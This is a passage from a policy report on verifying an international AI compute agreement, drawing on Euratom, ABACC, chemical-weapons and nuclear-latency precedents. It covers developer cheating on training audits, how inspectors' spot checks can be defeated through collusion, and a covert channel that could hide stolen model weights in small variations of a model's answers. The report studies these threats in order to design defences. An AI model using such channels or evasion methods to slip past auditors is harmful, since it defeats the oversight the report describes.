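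The parties could reduce the quarrel by agreeing on the method before anyone calculates the results. A joint panel might set standard times for building a hall of a given size or installing a given number of chips, as the IAEA's experts did for secret plants. The panel would need to review these times at least once a year to keep up with new chips and training methods. The inspectorate could also allocate half of the inspection days by the square-root rule, which requires no judgment about any developer, and half by path analysis. In the example, Alder would get about 300 days, Birch 310, Cedar 165 and Elm 225. Every developer would then receive substantial inspection however the analysts ranked it, and a mistaken or biased estimate would affect the allocation half as much as it would under path analysis alone.

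## Sharing inspection among global, regional and rival inspectors

Governments that would dispute a global inspectorate's rankings might trust a regional body or their own inspectors more. The IAEA already works alongside two regional systems. Euratom inspects nuclear plants in the European Union, and ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

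### Euratom's power over companies

The 1957 treaty of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, requires the European Commission to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared. This test also works in France, which has nuclear weapons. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material meant for defence, but a French company that declares uranium as reactor fuel must use it as fuel. A similar rule might suit countries that will not give up military AI, because inspectors would check only whether a developer had done what it declared.

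The IAEA deals with a company through its government, and an inspector who is refused access can only report this to headquarters in Vienna. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, have a right of access to the company's premises, records and staff. If an operator refuses, the European Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards.

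The Commission can also punish the company. Article 83 of the treaty lists four sanctions: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators, and the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material. The last is possible because Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in its member states, and companies have only a right to use them. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration after it shipped enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. In 2006 it gave the operator of Sellafield in Britain a warning about its accounting.

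The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which binds "any person or undertaking" that sets up or operates a nuclear installation. Operators send their design information and monthly stock changes directly to the Commission. For each large plant, the Commission consults the operator and the government, then decides where to measure material and which records the operator must keep. It addresses the decision to the operator and sends the government a copy.

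The regulation took effect in July 2025 and replaced one from 2005. A European Commission review had found that the old rules worked but were becoming less effective as technology changed. Operators must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have settled the main design options for a new plant, so that inspectors can ask for changes early. Reporting is electronic, and holders of small or less sensitive stocks have less to report. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, notes in *Accession to the European Union treaty* that the new accounting forms do not apply until October 2028. The Commission plans to evaluate the regulation within ten years, which would be far too long for AI, since the transformer is less than ten years old.

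### How Euratom and the IAEA divide the work

Euratom had been inspecting plants for years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) existed. When the treaty's drafters discussed verification, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections amounted to Western allies inspecting one another. The compromise was INFCIRC/193, a 1977 agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons. Euratom continued its inspections, and the IAEA gained the right to verify Euratom's findings and take its own measurements.

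At first this often meant that an IAEA inspector watched a Euratom inspector work. In April 1992 the two organisations agreed on the New Partnership Approach, which allowed an inspector from either organisation to carry out a task for both. They also began to share cameras, seals, measuring instruments and laboratories, which let the IAEA reduce its effort in Europe considerably. Each still had to be able to reach its own conclusion, so the IAEA needed access to the raw data and ways to check that the shared equipment was working properly.

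Sharing saves money but makes the two conclusions less independent. If both organisations rely on one camera and somebody tampers with it, both will be wrong. Working together can also cause delay. The new regulation asks the Commission to respond promptly to operators on matters such as their lists of essential equipment, but acknowledges that the answer often does not depend on the Commission alone.

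France has a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, in force since 1981. The IAEA inspects only a few of the plants France has voluntarily offered for inspection, while Euratom's rules cover French civil plants in general. The regional system therefore constrains a nuclear-weapon state more than the global one does.

### How Brazil and Argentina came to inspect each other

In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in Brazil and Argentina ran enrichment programmes outside international safeguards, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Both governments refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987.

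Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. They set up a joint nuclear working group, and in 1987 President Alfonsín invited President Sarney to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had built in secret. Sarney returned the invitation the following year, and scientists and officials also exchanged visits. By the time the two countries signed a treaty on mutual inspection in July 1991, each had seen the other's most sensitive sites. The presidents also had a domestic reason to want inspectors, who would help them keep control of programmes that their armed forces had run.

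The treaty created ABACC. According to the workshop slides *ABACC and the Safeguards Regional System* (2019), a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians governs it, and each technical department has one officer from each country. ABACC draws on about 50 inspectors from each country, whom national nuclear authorities and laboratories lend for particular inspections. They inspect only in the other country. Each country's inspectors thus learn in detail how the other runs its plants, and know that their counterparts are learning the same about theirs.

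The inspections are much like the IAEA's. According to NTI, the two governments send ABACC their accounts, inspectors compare these with the plants' records and material, and ABACC can order a special inspection if it finds a serious discrepancy. In 2023, ABACC had 100 inspectors and carried out 108 inspections, covering 4,515 significant quantities of nuclear material, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

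Mutual inspection alone would not have reassured anyone else, since two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA therefore signed a four-party agreement, INFCIRC/435, which came into force in March 1994. It serves as both countries' comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). The IAEA and ABACC co-ordinate their visits but draw separate conclusions. They also train together. In December 2025 ABACC taught six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA how to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants, where the operator screens the centrifuges from view.

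Neither Brazil nor Argentina had an Additional Protocol (AP) in 2023, so the IAEA could draw a conclusion only about their declared nuclear material. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to accept a regional arrangement like ABACC, the two countries' joint inspectorate, in place of an AP when a country wanted to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology. A regional inspectorate can therefore give its members a reason to refuse wider access to the global one.

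### Fuel for submarines

In 1991, Brazil and Argentina gave up all nuclear explosions, including "peaceful" ones, but kept the right to build nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil has been working on one since 1979. The submarine is the hardest test of the shared inspection system so far, because inspectors cannot follow its fuel out to sea or examine its reactor without learning military secrets.

The model CSA lets a state take naval fuel out of safeguards. Article 13 of the four-party agreement instead provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use, which the parties have to work out. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil asked in December 2021 to begin talks and made a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA answered that November with its own outline of measures, and says it still needs to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted the fuel to weapons. Brazil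 will make the fuel in plants that the IAEA and ABACC already inspect. In September 2024 the two agencies and Brazil tested a way to check the design of a land-based prototype reactor during its construction while keeping sensitive parts hidden.

Japan's representative told the IAEA's Board of Governors in November 2025 that the talks had accelerated (Shimizu (2025), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The Board discussed the programme again on 18 November 2026, but apparently still had no arrangement to approve (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, Vienna (2026), in *IAEA Board of Governors 2026*). There is time to finish one, since *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

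Australia and South Korea also want nuclear submarines, and both are negotiating under the ordinary exemption. South Korea gave formal notice in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, warns that the three programmes will put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside the IAEA's accounting. Australia's submarines will use uranium enriched to at least 93 per cent, so each 1,000 kg will contain at least 930 kg of uranium-235, or about 37 significant quantities.

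The immediate danger is smaller than those figures suggest. Australia will receive sealed reactors that need no refuelling, and has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the cores. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, which it would have to enrich further to make a bomb. But Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse such promises, and a country with less benign intentions could cite the same exemption. Civil and military nuclear work can also be hard to separate. In Brazil, the navy owns all the country's enrichment technology, according to CSIS's *Brazil Moves Closer to Developing a Nuclear-Powered Submarine*. In September 2025, a Brazilian minister said the country might one day need nuclear weapons.

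Governments also disagree about who should settle the terms. China and some other states objected when Australia, Britain and the United States proposed to set the standard for everyone. Australia wants IAEA staff to negotiate each arrangement confidentially and the Board to consider the result. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's mission in Vienna opposes any parallel process among member states, saying this could put political pressure on the staff.

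For AI, the Brazilian approach of special procedures is a better model than an exemption. Inspectors could count the chips entering and leaving a military data centre without seeing what they compute. If the parties limited such a site to the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations there would take about 19 months. If the agreement also capped the number of such sites, the count would limit how fast the military could complete an illegal run, though it would not reveal one.

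### An EU inspectorate under a global one

An EU body that inspected AI companies directly could build partly on existing law. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and, since August 2026, fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But it doesn't give the Commission the routine access to sites that Euratom inspectors have. A regulation modelled on Euratom's rules could require anyone operating a large cluster in the EU to declare it, keep records of the jobs run on it and admit inspectors. The operator would report to the same body whether its owner was French or American, which would avoid arguments between member states about which of them was responsible.

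The EU could not easily copy Euratom's strongest sanction, because it doesn't own the chips. It could fine a company or order it to switch a cluster off. Exporters might also lease chips on condition that users return them after a serious violation, though taking back 100,000 chips would be slow.

A global inspectorate would then check the EU body's work. How much effort this saved would depend on whether it was worried about EU inspectors protecting the company or about them being careless or cutting corners. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site are missing. EU inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would expect to find about three missing, so to protect the company they would need to falsify only those three results. A global inspector who rechecked 30 of the 300 chips would have about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified result. If the EU inspectors had instead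 falsified 30 results out of carelessness or to save work, the chance would be about 96 per cent.

Spot checks therefore catch sloppy inspection with little effort, but they are poor at catching collusion. To catch collusion, the global body would have to choose the chips itself and receive their signed replies directly, at the same moment as the EU body. This takes little extra work once the chips can identify themselves. It would be much harder for checks that need a person on site, such as tracing cables.

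The EU would be a useful place to try this, but its inspectors would see little frontier training because most large AI clusters are in the United States and China. An American developer could train a model at home and sell it in Europe. The AI Act would apply to the model, but inspectors of European data centres would have no training to inspect.

### American and Chinese inspectors on ABACC's pattern

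If the United States and China each sent inspectors to the other's data centres, neither would have to rely on an international staff it suspected of bias. However, they lack some of the conditions that allowed Brazil and Argentina to inspect each other.

Brazil and Argentina had programmes of roughly similar size and sophistication, so each revealed about as much as it learned. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Gomes, the United States has about five times China's capacity in large clusters. If China had two million declared chips and the United States ten million, American inspectors would need about 375 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 16,000 were missing. Chinese inspectors would need about 1,900 for the same chance. China could send more inspectors, but American companies would still show a competitor more of their methods than they saw in return.

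The change to civilian rule has no close parallel either. The United States has long had a civilian government, and the Communist Party already controls China's army. Neither leadership needs foreign inspectors to help it control a secret programme run by its generals. Both governments also want their companies to lead in frontier AI, whereas Brazil and Argentina had decided they would be safer if neither had the bomb.

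Exchange visits are the condition the American and Chinese governments could most easily create. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but did not tour each other's data centres. The governments could start with one site each, similar in size and with no secret work in progress, so that the sites would be on a par even if the countries were not. Engineers could practise counting chips and reading power meters, and learn which requests the hosts refused. A failed visit at this stage would do far less harm than one under a treaty.

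Choosing inspectors would be harder than in South America, where ABACC borrows experts from national nuclear institutes. Many of the people who best understand a training cluster work for companies that compete with its owner, and a Chinese engineer who had spent a week in an American data centre would be valuable to an employer at home. The two governments could use permanent civil servants and bar them from working in industry for some years after they leave. Permanent staff may also become less partisan. In the US-Russian expert talks that NTI helped to organise in 2019 and 2020, participants agreed more widely than the organisers had expected, and Americans and Russians who had worked at the IAEA often agreed with each other when former officials of their own governments did not share their view.

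Rivals have exchanged inspectors without trusting each other much. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No third party had the right to inspect in their place. By contrast, the IAEA could continue its inspections in Brazil and Argentina under the four-party agreement if relations between the two countries broke down.

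### Who draws the conclusion

An American-Chinese commission with two members from each side, like ABACC's, could easily split two to two over whether a developer had cheated. The two countries would then need a third party that could reach its own finding. A global inspectorate could take part in some visits and receive the same signed data as both governments. It would have to base its finding on what it could verify itself, as participants in the NTI talks agreed the IAEA must.

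This would mean more inspectors at each site, and operators would complain about answering the same questions twice. A single visit with one set of instruments would cost less, as Euratom and the IAEA found, but instruments shared by rivals must be protected from tampering by either side. For example, each government could supply its own power meter for the same cable, and the global body could compare the readings. Two meters cost very little compared with a data centre, and if their readings differed, inspectors would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

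The parties should also decide in advance what happens when inspectors disagree. A Chinese team might report computing at an American site as unexplained when the global body considered it normal. If one inspectorate's finding were enough to establish a violation, each country could accuse the other at will. If both had to agree, a single inspectorate under political pressure could block every case. A better rule might require a new joint measurement within a few days of any disagreement, after which the global body would publish its conclusion and any dissent. Operators would have to preserve their logs and copies of the weights in the meantime.

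## Protecting secrets during inspections

Inspections can expose an operator's secrets even if it follows the rules. A competitor could learn how its machines work and copy them. A foreign state could learn which buildings to bomb or which networks to break into. Some of what inspectors see, such as a centrifuge design or a model's advice on making a virus, could also help someone build a weapon.

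Baker and colleagues think that lists of data centres are much less sensitive than model weights and algorithms. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### From secrecy duties to yes-or-no instruments

The mildest protection is a duty of confidentiality. INFCIRC/153 obliges the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. Staff may not pass on what they learn, even to their own governments. The IAEA can dismiss an employee who breaches this duty, but only a national court could imprison them.

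A government may also reject an inspector without giving a reason, when the IAEA proposes the name or at any time afterwards. States can use this power to keep out suspected spies, but they can also abuse it. In September 2023 Iran excluded several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment specialists.

A stricter rule applies if a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive. Inspectors must then read the design documents on the state's premises and leave them there, provided they can come back and read them again. The danger is that the state then controls the evidence. From February 2021, Iran kept what IAEA cameras recorded at its centrifuge workshops, and years later the IAEA had still not seen the recordings.

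Under managed access, inspectors enter the building but see only part of it. The Additional Protocol (AP) lets a state request this to protect trade secrets, maintain safety or keep information from people who could use it to build a bomb. The state might cover a machine or agree on a route with inspectors in advance. These limits must still let inspectors give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

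The strictest protection is an instrument that shows inspectors only yes-or-no answers. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's shape and exact composition are secret, so a detector in a closed box would measure the radiation, and lights on the outside would show whether the container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The host had to be sure that the box leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to give a false yes. The governments never put the system into use.

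### Centrifuge halls in Europe, Japan and Brazil

A centrifuge plant built to make reactor fuel can make weapons material if the operator rearranges the pipes between the machines. Inspectors might miss this if they stayed outside the hall and measured only the declared uranium going in and out, but they might learn how to build a centrifuge if they could walk around inside freely.

Six countries with an interest in centrifuges (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) discussed the problem with the IAEA and Euratom from 1980. In 1983 these talks, known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, settled on a small number of unannounced visits, between 4 and 12 a year for a plant of about a million separative work units. The operator has to let inspectors into the hall within two hours of their request. This gives the operator time to cover sensitive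 parts but not to return altered pipework to its declared arrangement. Inspectors look for changes in the pipework and can take radiation measurements.

Suppose an operator had to keep an illegal arrangement in place for two months. If inspectors came at random times, 4 visits a year would give them about a 52 per cent chance of arriving at least once during those months, and 12 would give them about 89 per cent.

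In 2004, before its enrichment plant at Resende opened, Brazil put screens around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them. It said the machines were an original design with commercial value. Some foreign critics suspected that Brazil was hiding parts copied from a European model, and others worried that Iran would demand the same treatment. In November 2004, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges and measure the uranium entering and leaving, while the centrifuges themselves stayed covered.

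The compromise was reasonable, because an inspector does not need to see a rotor to find out whether uranium is missing. But the screens, which are still in place, hide the machines, so inspectors find it harder to judge how much the plant could produce and have to rely more on measurements and swipe samples.

For AI, even two hours' notice would be too long, because an operator can delete a job's data in minutes. The developer would have to commit to a record before inspectors announced a visit.

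### Private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is in one respect a closer precedent for AI than nuclear safeguards are, because many of the sites it covers belong to competing private companies that have no connection with weapons. Before the pandemic, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visited 241 industrial sites a year.

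The convention's *Confidentiality Annex* has four parts, on handling information, the conduct of staff, protecting sensitive installations during inspections, and breaches. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The host can point out equipment, papers and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. If an employee leaks a secret, the OPCW's director-general investigates and can lift the employee's immunity from prosecution. The OPCW is not liable, however, so a company that lost a valuable process could not claim damages from it. AI developers could lose far more from a single leaked file, so they would probably want an insurance fund.

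States can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a place where they suspect cheating, with as little as 12 hours' notice (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Under the treaty, the host may protect its secrets by removing papers, shrouding equipment, logging off computers and having inspectors enter a random sample of buildings instead of all of them. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The inspectors' software can do this by comparing a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and hiding everything else.

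These rules are largely untested because, as Baker and colleagues point out, no state has ever used a challenge inspection. They are also slow, allowing the host up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before it must let inspectors into the site. In that time, the 100,000-chip site from earlier examples could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Leaks, and spying through inspections in Iraq

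There is no well-known case of a company losing an industrial secret through an IAEA or OPCW inspector. This is encouraging but weak evidence that inspections keep secrets safe, since a company might never find out that an inspector had passed its secrets to a rival. The most damaging nuclear leak came from an industry insider, A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in 1975 while working for a contractor and later led Pakistan's enrichment programme.

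The inspectorates' own files have been less secure. In 2018 Dutch officials expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The IAEA reported in 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents. OPCW staff have leaked internal papers about an alleged chemical attack in Syria.

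The worst misuse of inspections for intelligence took place in Iraq. From 1991 the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, with experts borrowed mostly from governments. In 1996 the commission began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding evidence. In early 1999 The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the relay stations for the commission's remote cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military messages without telling the commission.

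For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and many people had dismissed the accusation as an excuse. Inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and none returned to look for these weapons until November 2002. The UN replaced the commission with a new body whose staff it paid directly.

An AI inspectorate would install far more electronics than UNSCOM did, and one of the parties would often have made them. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published designs, and that operators take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden parts. Cankaya and colleagues propose a network device with optical splitters that let the operator confirm that inspectors receive only hashes. The operator's own equipment forwards the hashes at fixed times, because a spy could otherwise hide a message in the timing.

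### What AI inspectors need to know

| Secret | What inspectors must establish | What they need not see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model is the one in the developer's record | The weights themselves |
| Architecture | How many operations each token takes | How the layers fit together |
| Training methods | The declared code produced the model, without wasted work | The code, if a trusted machine can check it |
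| Training data | The number of tokens, and whether any banned material is present | Most of the text |
| Customer records | The declared inference served real customers | Most names and messages |

The easiest way to protect the weights is to limit how much information can leave the inspection. A two-terabyte file contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while an automatic test that reports only pass or fail reveals at most one bit. A thousand such tests would reveal at most 125 bytes, about as much as a long sentence. Training methods are harder to protect this way because a useful trick may take only a few lines to describe, and an inspector who had read the code could remember it.

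Baker and colleagues prefer software that does the analysis automatically, though its programmers would have to foresee every kind of cheating. Human auditors could investigate unexpected findings but would learn more of the developer's secrets. AI auditors might investigate them too and have their memories wiped afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. If an automatic test gave an ambiguous result, the developer's own employees could examine the record before any inspector saw the code.

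Customer records raise a different problem, because the customers have not agreed to inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small users, letting large ones keep their own logs, deleting records after a few days if there is no discrepancy, or storing only a random sample. They estimate that storing the data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. The main obstacles are privacy law and the fact that some customers insist that companies keep none of their data.

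### Rerunning part of a training run

A developer can prove that it trained a model as declared without handing over the model. The method builds on hashes of the weights and logs, which the developer would deposit anyway to keep the record continuous between inspections.

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, with the data, code and settings needed to continue from there.
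2. It calculates a hash of each saved record and sends the hashes to the inspectors, which commits it to the records without revealing them.
3. After the hashes arrive, the two sides choose some stretches of the run at random. Each side can seal a random number before seeing the other's, and they combine the two so that neither controls the choice.
4. The developer brings the records for those stretches to an isolated machine, which checks them against the hashes.
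5. The machine repeats the training from the start of each stretch and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.
6. It reports a pass or a fail, and the two sides watch while its memory is wiped.

Under Baker and colleagues' plan, neither side has to trust the other with the whole system. The inspectors provide and operate the computers, while the developer controls the room around them and can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit what goes through the cables.

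Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 10,000 equal stretches. Repeating one stretch on 1,000 H100s, at the training speed used earlier, would take about seven hours. As with missing chips, 300 random checks would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching a fraud that affected 1 per cent of the stretches. Those checks would use 3 per cent of the original compute but occupy the 1,000 chips for about 87 days, so inspectors would want more chips.

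Smaller frauds take more checking to find. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect false entries in 0.1 per cent of the records with 96 per cent confidence. With stretches of training as long as these, inspectors would have to repeat about a third of the run. The developer could shorten each check by saving its work more often, but even 10,000 copies of a two-terabyte model would fill 20 petabytes, and the developer would also have to save the other numbers needed to restart training.

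Random checks could also miss a developer that joined two genuine training runs and presented them as one, because only the join would be false. To catch this, Baker and colleagues recommend a low-compute test of every segment of the run, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

### Cost, accuracy and readiness in 2026

Repeating a training run seldom gives exactly the same weights, even when nobody cheats. Chips round off their results, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so tiny differences build up. Inspectors have to allow some difference, but not enough for a developer to cheat undetected.

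In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest reruns differed across graphics chips and rejected anything outside that range. They compared the gradients, the adjustments that training calculates at each step, instead of the weights. Their method caught every cheat they tried, including skipped data, lower numerical precision and an attack designed to stay within the allowed range. It added 14.3 per cent to the computation. Keeping records every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage almost 2,000-fold.

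With a fixed setup, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest results. But if a 0.5 per cent rate applied independently to each of 300 stretches, an honest developer would have about a 78 per cent chance of failing at least one check. A failed check should therefore lead to a second rerun before anyone makes an accusation.

Su and colleagues tested further training of existing models, not a full frontier training run from scratch. They also assumed a different adversary, a cloud company that cuts corners to save money and would lose a deposit if caught. The loss of a deposit would do little to deter a government. Their method also does not keep the training data private during a dispute, so AI inspectors would still need the isolated machine.

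A protected area inside an ordinary chip, called a secure enclave, could replace that machine for some checks. The enclave encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it is running. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that hashes the results passing between groups of layers, so that an enclave too small for the full run can later rerun a few layers for a few steps.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on private safety questions in an H100 enclave. The enclave hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. A developer can also redact parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the protection adds less than 5 per cent to the computing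 required.

The pilot showed that two organisations on friendly terms would trust such a system with real secrets. The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together, and in the pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud. China would have to trust an American manufacturer not to help the American government. Enclaves also have bugs. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own enclave technologies and those of its rival AMD, and the cheap attack on server processors described earlier came a year later.

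A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation on hidden numbers gave the stated result. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that such proofs took about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model normally. They added that existing methods hid the model's weights but not its architecture, which many developers guard closely.

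Such proofs have since become faster, but the auditor still has to know the model's architecture. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer fixes its weights before the auditor chooses test passages, then proves how well the model predicts those passages. For a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. An ordinary pass through the model would take about 0.03 seconds at the H100 speed used earlier, so making the proof took roughly 4,000 times as long. The earlier estimate assumed one token per proof, so the two ratios are not directly comparable.

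The proof also shows only how the finished model performs, not how much compute went into it. Liang and colleagues say that proving the whole training process would take too much computation to be practical. An earlier system they cite needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

For an inspectorate starting work in 2027, the best choices are probably the isolated machine for checking training and enclaves for testing finished models, if both sides accept the chip's manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs might suit a developer willing to publish its architecture. No one has yet shown that any of these methods can verify a frontier training run when a government is determined to cheat.

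### Why one leak of weights is worse

After Khan brought home stolen centrifuge designs in 1975, Pakistan still had to buy parts, build a plant, make the centrifuges work and enrich the uranium. That took about a decade and gave other governments time to notice. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would already have the finished product. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 25 H100s, so the thief could use it within days.

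If a stolen model has a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, it remains just as dangerous after better models appear, and nobody can recall the copies. Its commercial value falls as better models appear, whereas a centrifuge design stays useful for decades.

Even a closely watched connection can leak data, because a model's answers vary slightly for innocent reasons and someone who controlled the system could hide data in those variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could send out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is producing answers and the thief controls all of them. Inspectors could reduce the leak by requiring software that gives exactly the same answer each time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software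 in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

Inspection should never create another copy of the weights outside the developer's control. The isolated machine could be kept at the developer's site, just as sensitive nuclear drawings are kept on the inspected country's premises. Inspectors would secure the machine, while the developer would control who enters. The inspectorate's headquarters would store only hashes and test results, so a break-in there would not expose the weights.

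## What a fully compliant party can still do

Even if inspections were perfect, a party that had obeyed every rule might be able to break them at short notice, because it may already lawfully hold most of the equipment, material and skills it needs. This ability is called latency, and Japan is the usual nuclear example. The time a party would need after deciding to cheat is called its breakout time.

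### Japan's plutonium in 2025

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) from Japan's Cabinet Office. More than three-quarters of it was in Britain and France, where companies had separated it from Japanese spent fuel. The last column of the table shows each amount divided by 8 kg, the significant quantity (SQ) for plutonium.

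| Where | Plutonium, kg | SQ, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plants in Japan | 3,907 | 490 |
| Reactors and laboratories in Japan | 2,224 | 280 |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| All | 44,392 | 5,550 |

These 5,550 SQs do not equal 5,550 bombs, because a skilled designer could make a weapon with less than one SQ. But Japan could not use the plutonium in Europe unless Britain or France released it. Much of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium, as powder or finished fuel. A bomb-maker would first have to separate it and turn it into metal, which the IAEA expects to take one to three weeks. Only about 67 per cent of the plutonium in Japan is fissile (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241), which is well below weapons grade.

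Japan would also need a weapon design and a way to deliver the weapon. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported on an internal government study that estimated Japan would need three to five years to build a prototype warhead. Some outside estimates are as short as six months.

### How the stock built up

Japan has almost no oil, gas or uranium of its own, so its planners intended to separate plutonium from spent fuel and burn it in fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use. Japanese power companies sent spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing, and a smaller plant opened at Tokai in 1977. But Japan never brought breeders into commercial use. The prototype, Monju, had a sodium fire in 1995 and hardly ran afterwards, and the government decided to scrap it in 2016.

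The power companies turned instead to mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that some ordinary reactors can burn. In 2009 they aimed to have 16 to 18 reactors using it by 2015, and in 2020 they cut this to 12 by 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). The Fukushima accident in 2011 had shut down most of the country's reactors. The four reactors that can now use MOX could together burn about 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year, but none loaded any MOX in 2025. That year 1.3 tonnes of plutonium came back from France as finished fuel, which raised the stock inside Japan from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes but left Japan's total at home and abroad unchanged.

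Japan's stated principle is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, but that purpose can be far in the future. In its *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026), the Japan Atomic Energy Agency lists 3.6 tonnes for research and expects to use none of it before April 2029. Its experimental reactor would burn about 0.1 tonnes a year, so the supply would last about 36 years.

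In July 2018 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, adopted a policy of reducing the country's plutonium stock and keeping it below its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. The stock has since fallen by about 3 tonnes. A handout for the commission projects 43.7 tonnes in March 2027 and 43.6 a year later, then a rise to 45.0 in March 2029, because Japan plans to start separating plutonium again and expects to burn none that year. This would still be under the 2018 ceiling, but the ceiling is Japan's own policy, and IAEA inspectors have no power to enforce it.

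### Rokkasho in 2026

The new plutonium would come from the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Aomori Prefecture. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that construction began in 1993, with completion due in 1997, and that the operator has postponed completion 27 times. The furnace that seals radioactive waste in glass broke down during trials that began in 2006, and after Fukushima the regulator applied much stricter safety standards. *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), also from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, adds that many of the operator's senior executives come from the power companies that own it and are not experts in reprocessing.

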